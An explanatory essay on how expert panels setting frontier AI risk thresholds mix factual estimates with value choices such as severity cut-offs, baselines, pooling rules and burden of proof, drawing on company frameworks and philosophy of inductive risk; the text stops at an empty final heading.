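# Separating factual from value judgments when expert panels set AI risk thresholds

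## What an AI risk threshold estimates and what it chooses

An AI risk threshold is the point at which a developer or government treats a model as too dangerous to build or release without further safeguards. These thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and cover a few severe harms, mainly biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. Setting a threshold requires estimating how much harm a model with a given ability would cause and deciding how much harm is tolerable. Companies and governments ask technical experts to help, and an expert who gives a single number or level of ability combines the estimate and the decision in one answer.

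At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". The promise, quoted at length in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), does not specify who decides what is intolerable. Each company can also choose how to define its thresholds, using terms such as model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, and the setting in which people will use the model. Ministers at the same summit declared that governments also intended to identify such thresholds. Legislators have since started to turn the companies' promise into a legal duty, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 as examples.

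Fixing a threshold in advance leaves more time to prepare defenses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that defenses against biological or cyber misuse can take a long time to build, and that companies' decisions tend to be ad hoc without a threshold. Koessler and colleagues add that a company that has already built a model has strong incentives to argue that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and that a limit set beforehand makes this harder. They concede that the pressure may shift to the risk estimate, since a company that cannot change the limit has more to gain from a low estimate.

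### Three kinds of threshold

In this literature, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A *risk threshold* limits that combination directly. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues sketch a possible AI version, in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. In 2024 they found no company that appeared to have clear limits like this. Aviation regulators can work from accident data and well-understood failures, but AI developers have little of either.

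Most developers use a *capability threshold*, a level of model ability at which they require extra safeguards, as a stand-in for risk because ability is easier to measure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" biological and chemical level if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known threat. But harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

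A *compute threshold* is set on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Anyone with the training records can check the figure, but it is a poor indicator of harm because an efficient small model may have dangerous abilities that an inefficient large one lacks. Koessler and colleagues, like the Frontier Model Forum, would use compute only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination.

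*Uplift* is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI model. For example, a model provides uplift if it lets a novice finish a step of weapons work that they could not finish with a search engine and textbooks. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. If rival models already offer the same dangerous help with few safeguards, one more such model adds little marginal risk, even if the total risk is high.

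*Risk tolerance* is the amount of risk that a person, company or society is willing to accept. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that releases a system in the belief that it increases by 0.01% the risk of a malicious actor acquiring a biological weapon. The 0.01% is an estimate that other people could check or dispute, while the company's willingness to release the system despite that increase reflects its risk tolerance. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Studies of reactors can show where a plant falls relative to those limits, but they could not have determined what the limits should be.

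### Who sits on the panels

Several kinds of expert body are involved in AI thresholds, usually including a safety group inside the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from different departments. It reviews test results, determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and judges whether the safeguards are adequate. The company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. The group may also ask outside specialists, such as experts in biological risk, for an independent opinion on the evidence. These specialists need not know much about AI.

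Government advisers play a minor role. OpenAI takes feedback from the US government, where appropriate, when it decides which capabilities to track. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it also committed to having government agencies test an upcoming model.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure in ISO 31000, the international standard for managing risk. An organization first sets its criteria for acceptable risk. It then carries out risk *analysis*, which estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, followed by risk *evaluation*, which compares the result with the criteria. Separating the estimate from the tolerance is therefore ordinary in older fields. In OpenAI's arrangement, a single group does the analysis and then advises on whether the remaining risk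 is low enough, without a numerical criterion to compare it with.

### Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, word by word

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cyber level when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This wording comes from version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026 and still current as of December, and is unchanged from the September 2025 version. Despite its name, the level is closer to a risk threshold than most. Anterola and colleagues class it as outcome-based because it depends on harm in the world as well as on what the model can do.

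| Words | What they ask | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "uplift" | How much more an attacker achieves with the model than without it | Evidence, from trials that compare the two |
| "additional" | How much harm comes on top of a baseline | Evidence, once someone has picked the baseline |
| "expected harm" | The likelihood of each harm multiplied by its size | Evidence in principle, with wide uncertainty |
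| "high impact" | Which attacks count | Evidence for the impact of each attack, a choice for where "high" begins |
| "sufficient" | Whether the uplift is enough to produce the harm described | Evidence, but only after someone has fixed "severe" |
| "severe scale" | How much harm should trigger safeguards | A choice |

The factual words are hard to apply, but it is fairly clear what applying them would involve. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from each type of attack as the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. The additional harm is the figure with AI minus the figure without it. In an invented example, criminals without the model make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $50 million, for an expected loss of $1 billion. With the model, they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, so the expected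 loss rises to $2.25 billion and the additional harm is $1.25 billion a year.

Real inputs are much less certain than that. Anterola and colleagues rely on an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Better surveys and tests would narrow such gaps.

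No survey could establish whether $1.25 billion a year is "severe". Google DeepMind ranks severe harm above "significant" harm but gives a figure for neither. The framework does not define "sufficient" either, but in context it means sufficient for harm at severe scale, so most of the value judgment lies in deciding what counts as "severe".

"Expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the expected loss must itself be severe, or that the model must add to the expected loss from severe events. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a $200 billion attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, which adds $200 million a year to the expected loss. That is probably too small to count on the first reading, but it crosses the threshold on the second. Experts who agreed on every probability could still disagree about whether the model crosses the threshold, so the people who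 wrote it would have to say which reading they intended.

The baseline is another choice, and Google DeepMind states its own in a footnote, which explains that "additional" means relative to a world without generative AI. The company may still deploy a model that reaches the level after bringing the remaining risk to "an acceptable level". At that stage it considers, among other things, what other publicly available models can do, so a model could count as dangerous against the first baseline and acceptable against the second. Google DeepMind puts no number on "acceptable" and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. It describes the aim as mitigation in proportion to risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation", but how much safety to give up for innovation depends on how much risk one is willing to tolerate.

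### OpenAI's "High" cyber level

OpenAI's definition of "High" cyber capability, by contrast, mentions no deaths, dollars or probabilities. A model qualifies if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A technical panel could largely settle whether a model qualifies, although some of the terms are loose. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes the same level as including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, which sounds like a lower bar than automating a whole operation.

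The "High" threshold still depends on an unstated tolerance for risk. Whoever set it at this point had to judge that models just below it were safe enough to release without the safeguards that "High" requires. OpenAI's published reasoning is that removing the bottlenecks "may upset" the balance between attackers and defenders, but OpenAI does not say how large or how likely an upset it would accept.

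Elsewhere in its framework, OpenAI defines severity more exactly than Google DeepMind does. It counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. On likelihood, it says only that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so it specifies the severity part of a risk threshold but not the likelihood part.

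Because one company's wording turns on harm and the other's on ability, the two can diverge. Anterola and colleagues think that both describe roughly the same danger, yet they point out that a model could meet OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google DeepMind's. That might happen if the model could automate attacks but few criminals could get hold of it. (Anthropic, the third developer they compare, had no cyber threshold at all in the February 2026 version of its policy.)

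OpenAI's decision about its model GPT-6 Astra involved both the estimate and the tolerance. "Critical", the level above "High", covers models that can, among other things, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra built a working chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser, among similar results, and concludes that the model is "Critical". Outsiders with access could in principle repeat those tests.

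In the same document, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. Part of the evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for an earlier model. The remaining 8.5% does not measure the harm that gets through, because further layers of monitoring back up the refusals. Even a perfect measure of that harm would not settle whether it was small enough.

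OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and appears to still be in force in December 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the framework would change, and the company applied the existing wording to Astra in September.

### What would happen, and how much of it is acceptable

Both companies' thresholds combine an estimate of what would happen if people had access to a model with a given ability, under given safeguards, with a judgment about how much of that is acceptable. A technical panel, meaning experts on what models can do and what harm would follow, has the knowledge to attempt the estimate. A tolerance-setting body, which might be a legislature, a regulator, a company board or a panel of citizens, makes the judgment. One group may do both jobs, as long as it reports the estimate and the judgment separately.

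In its April update, Google DeepMind left its cyber threshold unchanged but raised the level of security it recommends for models that reach it, citing the danger from insiders and non-state attackers. Outsiders cannot tell from the update whether the company now thinks those attackers are more capable or has become less willing to accept a risk it already knew about. When a threshold combines these two judgments, outsiders cannot tell whether a dispute about it rests on evidence or on preference, so a critic who wants to change it does not know whether to present new test results or argue about how much risk the public should have to accept.

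## Finding the value choices inside technical work

A regulator that asks a technical panel only to estimate a risk can also hand it part of the decision about how much risk to tolerate, because technical questions often contain value choices. Suppose a regulator asks a panel for the chance that releasing a certain model will lead to a catastrophic cyberattack. To answer, someone has to decide how much damage makes an attack catastrophic, how many years to count and what to compare the release with. If the regulator leaves these points open, each expert will settle them privately, and the regulator will receive a percentage without knowing which choices went into it.

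### A test to apply before anyone answers

An auditor can find these choices by asking, for each term in the question, whether two people who agree on every fact would still disagree about it. They would have little to dispute about how many firms paid a ransom last year, because records and surveys provide evidence on that, so the panel can keep the term. But they might well disagree about whether a ransom counts as harm if an insurer repays it, and no record would settle that. The tolerance-setting body should make such choices in writing before the panel starts.

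"Every fact" here has to mean all the evidence available at the time. Two people who also knew the future would not need probabilities or safety margins, so the test would miss every choice about how to act under uncertainty.

Many terms, such as "additional" in Google DeepMind's threshold, combine facts with a value choice, and the auditor has to separate the two. It also helps to work out the result under each reasonable alternative, since nobody needs to argue over a choice that barely changes it.

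Eight choices come up in almost any question about AI risk: which harms count, the severity cut-off, the baseline, the time window and population, the unit of harm, how to pool the experts' answers, the safety margin and the burden of proof.

### What counts as harm

Companies have mostly settled on a short list of harms without explaining their choice. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies for the research group SaferAI. Nine of the twelve cover between two and four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, and most give no reason for leaving others out. Two people could agree on how likely AI is to manipulate voters or discriminate against minorities and still disagree about whether those harms belong on the list. Participants at a session that the OECD and the UK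 AI Security Institute held during the 2025 AI Action Summit warned against groupthink on this point. According to the OECD's summary, *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, they thought people might prioritize different risks depending on their expertise, influence or values.

Someone also has to decide whether benefits offset harms. In a rough calculation with illustrative inputs, Anterola and colleagues estimated that giving the public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would cause an extra $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. That total leaves out any help the model gives to defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the extra losses from phishing and other common crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. How much defenders gain is a factual question, but deciding whether their gain can make up for other people's losses is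 a value choice, because the victims may not be the ones who benefit.

Cut-offs for severity vary even more. The table compares the cut-offs that Anterola and colleagues report for two state laws with those in two companies' frameworks. The last column shows the monetary limit divided by the number of people, which is the price per person at which the two limits would be equally bad.

| Who set the cut-off | People harmed | Money lost | Implied price per person |
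|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) and New York (RAISE Act) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |

A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic under the first two standards but not under OpenAI's. An attack that killed 80 people and did little other damage would count only under the state laws. Experts who agreed on how likely each attack was would therefore report different chances of "catastrophe" if they used different definitions.

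The people who wrote these cut-offs may not have meant to put a price on a life, but any rule that treats deaths and dollars as alternatives implies one. Separate limits can also miss combined harm. An attack on hospitals that killed 40 people and cost $300 million would cross neither of California's limits, although at $20 million per person the total harm would come to $1.1 billion. Anterola and colleagues count cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, partly to avoid a conversion that people would contest, but nobody can add the two risks together without making that conversion.

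A unit of measurement can hide a value choice about how harm is spread across people. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recount an example from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. If harm is measured in total days of disability, one person disabled for a year counts the same as 365 people disabled for a day each. Starr observed that under some value systems each additional day is worse for a person than the last, so the year-long disability is worse than the 365 one-day disabilities.

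### Why two figures for cyber harm differ thirtyfold

Anterola and colleagues cite two estimates of yearly cyber harm, about $500 billion worldwide and $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI. The estimates differ by a factor of 30, and better data would close only part of that gap because the two figures measure different things.

The $500 billion estimate draws on a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and data on global cybersecurity spending. It includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and the cost of defenses, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. The FBI's figure is the sum of the losses in 859,532 complaints it received in 2024.

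No published breakdown of the gap appears in their paper, but invented shares show how it might divide:

- Suppose that $200 billion of the $500 billion is spending on defense and response. Leaving it out reduces the total to $300 billion.
- Suppose that 30% of the remaining harm falls on victims in the United States. Counting only them reduces the total to $90 billion.
- The rest of the gap, from $90 billion down to $16.6 billion, would then come from crimes that victims never reported and from errors in the estimates.

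The last step, a factor of about five, is factual, and better surveys would narrow it. The other two steps concern scope. Surveys can measure how much firms spend on defense and where victims live, but they cannot establish whether defense spending is a harm or whether an American regulator should count victims abroad.

The scope of the harm estimate matters when someone sets a tolerance as a percentage of existing harm. Suppose a regulator decides that no model may add more than 1% to yearly cyber harm. The limit is $5 billion if the regulator uses the worldwide figure and $166 million if it uses the FBI's. A model that added $1.25 billion a year would be well within the first limit but more than seven times the second.

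### Compared with what, for how long and for whom

Developers measure added risk from different starting points. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021 but, as Anterola and colleagues note, gives no baseline for its cyber thresholds. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a model that matched a dangerous rival might not cross it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers compare a new model with their own previous one.

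Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a steady rise in risk. Suppose that each of ten releases adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and that the company accepts any release that adds less than 0.5 points over the one before. Every release passes, but together they raise the chance by a full percentage point. If the company measured from a fixed baseline instead, the fifth release would reach the limit. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and warn that it can affect a whole industry.

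Stelling and colleagues describe how that could happen. If companies measure themselves against competitors, one company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest. They also cite a counterargument from the Frontier Model Forum, that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage while less careful rivals go ahead. The two sides can accept the same estimates, but they disagree about whether a company should answer for the risk it adds or for the total risk it contributes to. A panel can report the risk against both baselines with little extra work, but the body that sets the tolerance has to say which one the limit applies to.

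The choice of time window can also change whether a risk falls within a limit. A 0.1% chance each year amounts to about 1% over ten years and 3% over thirty, so the same risk would be within a 2% limit over ten years but exceed it over thirty.

The number of people exposed matters in a similar way. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, arguing that people normally accept risks of that size in everyday life. At that limit, one person would die in an average year if 10,000 people near a plant faced the full risk, and 33,000 would die if everyone in a country of 330 million faced it.

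Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. The same individual risk can accompany very different societal risks. If each of the world's 8 billion people has an individual risk of one in a million, that could mean about 8,000 scattered deaths every year or a one-in-a-million chance each year that everyone dies at once. A panel that reported only individual risk would give the same number for both, although many people would consider the second far worse.

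A yearly total can also mix many small losses with a few large ones. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues calculate comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. But California's $1 billion cut-off applies to a single incident, and most of these crimes would fall far below it.

### From several uncertain answers to one decision

Someone has to combine the experts' answers. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and one puts it at 10%. The median, or middle answer, is 0.1%. The mean is 1.09%. The geometric mean, which averages the answers on a multiplicative scale, is about 0.16%. If the limit is 0.5%, the model passes under the median and the geometric mean but fails under the mean.

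The choice of pooling rule is partly a factual question, because researchers can check which rule has been most accurate on questions with known answers. But there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and a lone warning affects the rules' results very differently. If the dissenting expert had said 50%, the median would still be 0.1%, while the mean would rise to 5.09%. Someone who thinks it much worse to ignore a correct warning than to heed a false one has a reason to prefer the mean, while the median may suit someone who worries that one eccentric expert could block a useful model. The tolerance-setting body should choose the rule before it sees the experts' estimates, because afterwards anyone can pick the rule that gives the result they want.

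A safety margin is room left between the estimated risk and the limit in case the estimate is too low. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one. It has to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that attackers get around. Companies often leave the margin out. Experts can say how wrong an estimate might be, but how much protection to require against that error is a value choice. If the best estimate is 0.2% and the limit is 1%, a model passes with a threefold margin but fails with a tenfold one.

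Margins can also build up without anyone deciding on the total. If a calculation multiplies five quantities and a cautious analyst doubles each of them, the result is 32 times the best estimate. It is better for the panel to give its best estimates with ranges that reflect its uncertainty, and for the tolerance-setting body to apply one margin at the end.

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Anterola and colleagues list results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed in none of ten attempts. Ten failures are what one would expect from a model that cannot carry out the attack. Statistically, though, they are also compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true success rate as high as 26%. If safeguards apply only once someone has shown that a model is dangerous, ten failures leave no case for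 them. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, ten failures are too few. (Mythos Preview, released two months after Opus 4.6, completed the attack in six of ten attempts.)

Companies have placed the burden of proof on different sides. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its "High" biological threshold, but it treated the model as if it did. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere leaves out radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks partly because it considers studies of their likelihood methodologically immature. That reason includes a value judgment, because it makes weak evidence count in favor of ignoring a risk. Philosophers discuss this problem as inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

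After an audit, the regulator's question about a catastrophic cyberattack might become: "In the twelve months after public release with the planned safeguards, how many cyberattacks do you expect that each cause more than $1 billion in direct losses and response costs worldwide, and how many would you expect in a world without generative AI?" The pooling rule, the safety margin and the burden of proof belong in separate written instructions to whoever turns the answers into a decision.

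### Who makes these choices now

Khlaaf and Myers West, both at the AI Now Institute, think technologists have taken over decisions that belong to the public. They say governments have not agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable, so AI companies and safety organizations have set tolerances themselves, often citing an arms race with China. They rely on Starr's view that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with quantifying the risk. Starr regarded experts in decision-making positions as a sign of an autocratic society.

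Their main concern is military and safety-critical AI, but the objection applies equally to thresholds for frontier models. It slightly overstates the current situation, since legislators in California and New York have now defined catastrophic harm in law. Even so, Anterola and colleagues point out that California penalizes a developer only for breaking its own framework, so each company still decides what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. Starr's career also shows how hard it is to keep factual and value judgments separate, because the proposed limit for nuclear power was an engineer's recommendation about how much risk to tolerate. Such a recommendation leaves the decision to others only if they can recognize it as a recommendation.

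Participants in the OECD session, who included people from the nuclear and aviation industries as well as AI companies, accepted that all thresholds involve value judgments. The OECD's summary adds that a bias toward quantification can hide this when thresholds are stated as probabilities. Readers can tell that the word "severe" reflects somebody's judgment, but when they see "1.09%" they have no reason to suspect that the median would have been 0.1%.

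The EU has a similar problem with technical standards. Its AI Act leaves much of the detail to CEN and CENELEC, European bodies in which technical experts, many of them from industry, write standards. These standards mostly cover high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than frontier models. In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) observe that standard-setting tends to exclude the public and give industry great influence. They expect easy agreement that AI should not kill people, but much harder negotiations over "hard normative questions", such as how much existing bias in training data is acceptable. In a companion paper, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, they criticize the EU for judging a system's trustworthiness by whether its risks are acceptable. The Regulatory Review's *Is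 the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) reports that they objected to the draft law's reliance on expert judgment and wanted more public participation.

Opening the standards bodies to more people has proved difficult. Most experts in a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, said civil society groups face prohibitive barriers, including the time required, the opacity of the process and the dominance of industry. According to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, if a developer can claim to have reduced a risk "as far as possible" by matching the state of the art, then the large companies whose practices shape it also decide how much risk is acceptable.

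SaferAI's scoring is the most detailed account of what the companies disclose. Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Eight of the twelve companies described in words, at least partially, the outcomes they wanted to avoid. None stated a tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability, and none documented a process for setting one. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input.

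These scores reflect SaferAI's own standard, which draws on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. (SaferAI also helped write one of the twelve frameworks, the one from the Emirati company G42.) The scores cover only what companies had published when SaferAI assessed them, and a company may have a precise limit that it keeps private. Low scores therefore show that outsiders cannot tell how much risk companies accept, not that companies accept too much. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders then have trouble noticing if it relaxes its standards.

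### Whether writing the choices down is enough

Technical teams have to make some of these choices before they can start work, because they cannot test a model for every possible harm or wait for a legislature to approve each test. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, argue that evaluators cannot avoid value judgments. They recommend identifying and documenting these judgments at the start, so that others can hold the evaluators to account. Laux and colleagues propose a related approach for European standards, called "ethical disclosure by default". The standards would require a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting, and would leave the ethical decisions to local stakeholders with the legitimacy to make them.

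A panel probably only needs to document a choice that does not affect the decision. In the example with ten experts, a limit of 2% makes the model acceptable under both the median and the mean, and a limit of 0.05% makes it unacceptable under both. In either case, the panel can name its pooling rule in a footnote. With a limit of 0.5%, the outcome depends on the pooling rule, so the body that sets the tolerance has to choose the rule.

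Sorting the choices this way also keeps the work manageable. Eight choices with two options each produce 256 combinations, and no board or legislature will debate them all. The panel should still test some choices together, because two choices that don't change a decision separately can reverse it together. For example, a 0.3% estimate stays under a 1% limit if only one of two choices doubles it, but exceeds the limit if both do.

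Weidinger and colleagues treat documentation as only a first step. They think a standard for "safe enough" is legitimate only if it comes from a suitable process, which might involve expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected. They also observe that early decisions about what to measure tend to persist. Even if a panel records its baseline as provisional, later teams may copy it to keep their results comparable. The tolerance-setting body should therefore set a date for reviewing any choice it delegates to the panel.

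## Whether experts can report facts without making value choices

Even a carefully audited question will not get a purely factual answer if experts must make further value choices to answer it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts must make such choices. The dispute concerns the *value-free ideal*, which Dressel's *Inductive risk* defines as the rule that scientists should, as far as they can, avoid significant non-epistemic value judgments in genuinely scientific choices. Non-epistemic values are moral, political and social ones. Epistemic values, such as simplicity and consistency, are supposed to help people find the truth, and few philosophers object to scientists using them.

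The dispute has practical consequences. In May and September 1981, the US Environmental Protection Agency reached opposite assessments of whether formaldehyde causes cancer, using the same data. Mayo (1988) accepts that value judgments enter risk assessments like these, but argues that it is still possible to work out what the data do and do not show about the size of the risk.

### An uplift trial with an unclear result

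Suppose a company wants to know whether a model helps novices complete a difficult laboratory step in making a biological weapon. It gives 100 novices the model and internet access, and another 100 internet access alone. Seventeen succeed with the model and ten without it, so the estimated uplift is 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, runs from about -2 to 16 points, so the model may help a great deal or not at all.

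Two panels examine the results. A regulator asks the *verdict panel* whether the model provides substantial uplift, and asks the *distribution panel* how probable each size of uplift is. To answer, the distribution panel has to combine the data with an assumption, made without the data, about how probable each size is. If it starts by treating all sizes as equally probable, it will report a 93% chance of some uplift, a 66% chance of at least 5 points, a 27% chance of at least 10 and a 5% chance of at least 15.

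### Why a verdict requires a value judgment

The classic argument against the value-free ideal comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It runs as follows:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
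4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

How much evidence scientists should require depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a moral question, so scientists make moral judgments in their work. In Rudner's example of factory testing, we demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later named this problem "inductive risk" (Winsberg 2024, *Managing Values in Science*).

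Rudner's argument applies even to a scientist with no biases, who would still have to decide when the evidence was strong enough to accept a hypothesis. He avoided two weaker arguments, that scientists choose their topics according to their values and that they have human biases. A defender of value-free science can reply that choosing a topic comes before the science starts and that bias is a fault to minimize, but neither reply answers Rudner's argument.

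The verdict panel is in this position. By a common convention, it would report an effect only if the 95% interval excluded zero, so its answer would be no. If it used an 80% interval, which runs from about 1 to 13 points, it would conclude that the model does help. Under the convention, a model with no effect would cause a false alarm in only about 5% of trials, but a trial of this size would miss a real uplift of 7 points about 70% of the time. A panel that follows the convention accepts a much higher chance of a miss than of a false alarm, even though a miss could contribute to mass deaths.

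The panel's members may never have thought about that trade-off. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, observes that a student or technician can apply a statistical cut-off correctly without understanding the trade-off behind it. The values then belong to whoever established the convention, and they persist through what Magnus, borrowing Per Wikman-Svahn's term, calls "value inertia".

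### Reporting probabilities instead

In the best-known reply to Rudner, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a test makes it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A veterinarian might reasonably use the batch on pet monkeys while a physician refused to give it to children. A scientist who accepted or rejected the hypothesis that the batch was safe would serve one of them badly, but both can use a probability.

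The same problem arises with the uplift trial, because a finding of "substantial uplift" could affect several decisions. The company might monitor suspicious requests, restrict the model to vetted biologists or cancel the release. A 66% chance of at least 5 points might justify monitoring but not cancellation, yet the verdict panel has to give one answer for all three decisions. The distribution panel leaves the company's board, or whoever else sets the tolerance, to decide what counts as substantial and how sure it needs to be before taking each measure.

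Rudner had anticipated this reply in 1953. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 66% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 66%, which requires judging that the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including those about probabilities. On this view, being 66% confident is a state of belief and doesn't require a further belief about the figure. Jeffrey still counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for a probabilistic view of science, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

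The objection has some force in the uplift trial. The 66% figure came from treating all sizes of uplift as equally likely before the trial. If earlier trials of similar models had found little effect, the panel might instead have started out expecting an uplift near zero, and almost certainly within 10 points of it. The same data would then give a 35% chance that the uplift is at least 5 points. If the board restricts access whenever that chance exceeds 40%, the panel's starting assumption determines whether access is restricted, but with a limit of 20%, the board would restrict access under either assumption.

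Earlier trials provide evidence on the factual question of which starting assumption is more accurate, but they may not settle it. If they do not, a panel that has to publish a single figure must choose between the assumptions. Under Jeffrey's proposal, the panel therefore avoids the largest value choices but still makes smaller ones when it produces the estimate.

### Values as a standard of proof

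Heather Douglas, a philosopher who revived Rudner's argument from 2000 onward, thinks experts should make such choices with the consequences in mind. *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* compares an expert to someone shouting "Fire!" in a building. People will act on the warning and may get hurt on the way out, so the person shouting has to consider what happens if it is wrong, but should not wait for certainty.

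Douglas distinguishes two roles for values so that this does not license wishful thinking. In the *direct* role, which Douglas rules out, a value serves as a reason to believe a claim. In the *indirect* role, which Douglas thinks experts need, a value helps determine how much evidence is enough. A member of the verdict panel who denies that there is uplift because safeguards would delay a profitable release is using a value directly. One who wants a larger trial before denying it, because missing real uplift could kill people, is using a value indirectly. New evidence can show which role a value is playing. If a trial with thousands of participants found no uplift, the cautious panelist should change their mind, and refusing to do so would show bias.

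The rule prevents experts from inventing facts, but it does not determine whose values set the standard of proof. A company's panel could demand 99% confidence before reporting uplift because a false alarm would cost the company revenue. Douglas's distinction alone does not exclude this, because the value is used indirectly, although Douglas does expect experts to weigh the consequences for society. In *Values, Bias and Replicability*, Sikorski (2024) makes the related argument that anyone who abandons the value-free ideal has to accept as legitimate some of the practices behind science's replication problems, including bias from a study's backers.

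Experts can also make value choices before they have an estimate to report. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study in which researchers exposed rats to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the same slides of liver tissue and disagreed about how many rats had cancer. Counting too few tumors would make dioxin look safer than it is, and counting too many would lead to needless regulation. One re-examination, sponsored by industry, contributed to weaker water-quality standards in Maine.

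The uplift trial's graders also have to decide what counts as a success. Suppose four of the seventeen successes with the model were borderline, for example because the product was barely pure enough, and none of the ten successes without it were. If the graders count those four as failures, the estimated uplift falls from 7 points to 3. Under the distribution panel's original assumption, the chance of at least 5 points drops from 66% to 33%. Reporting a full distribution doesn't remove this choice, because the graders made it before the panel saw the data.

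### How far hedging can go

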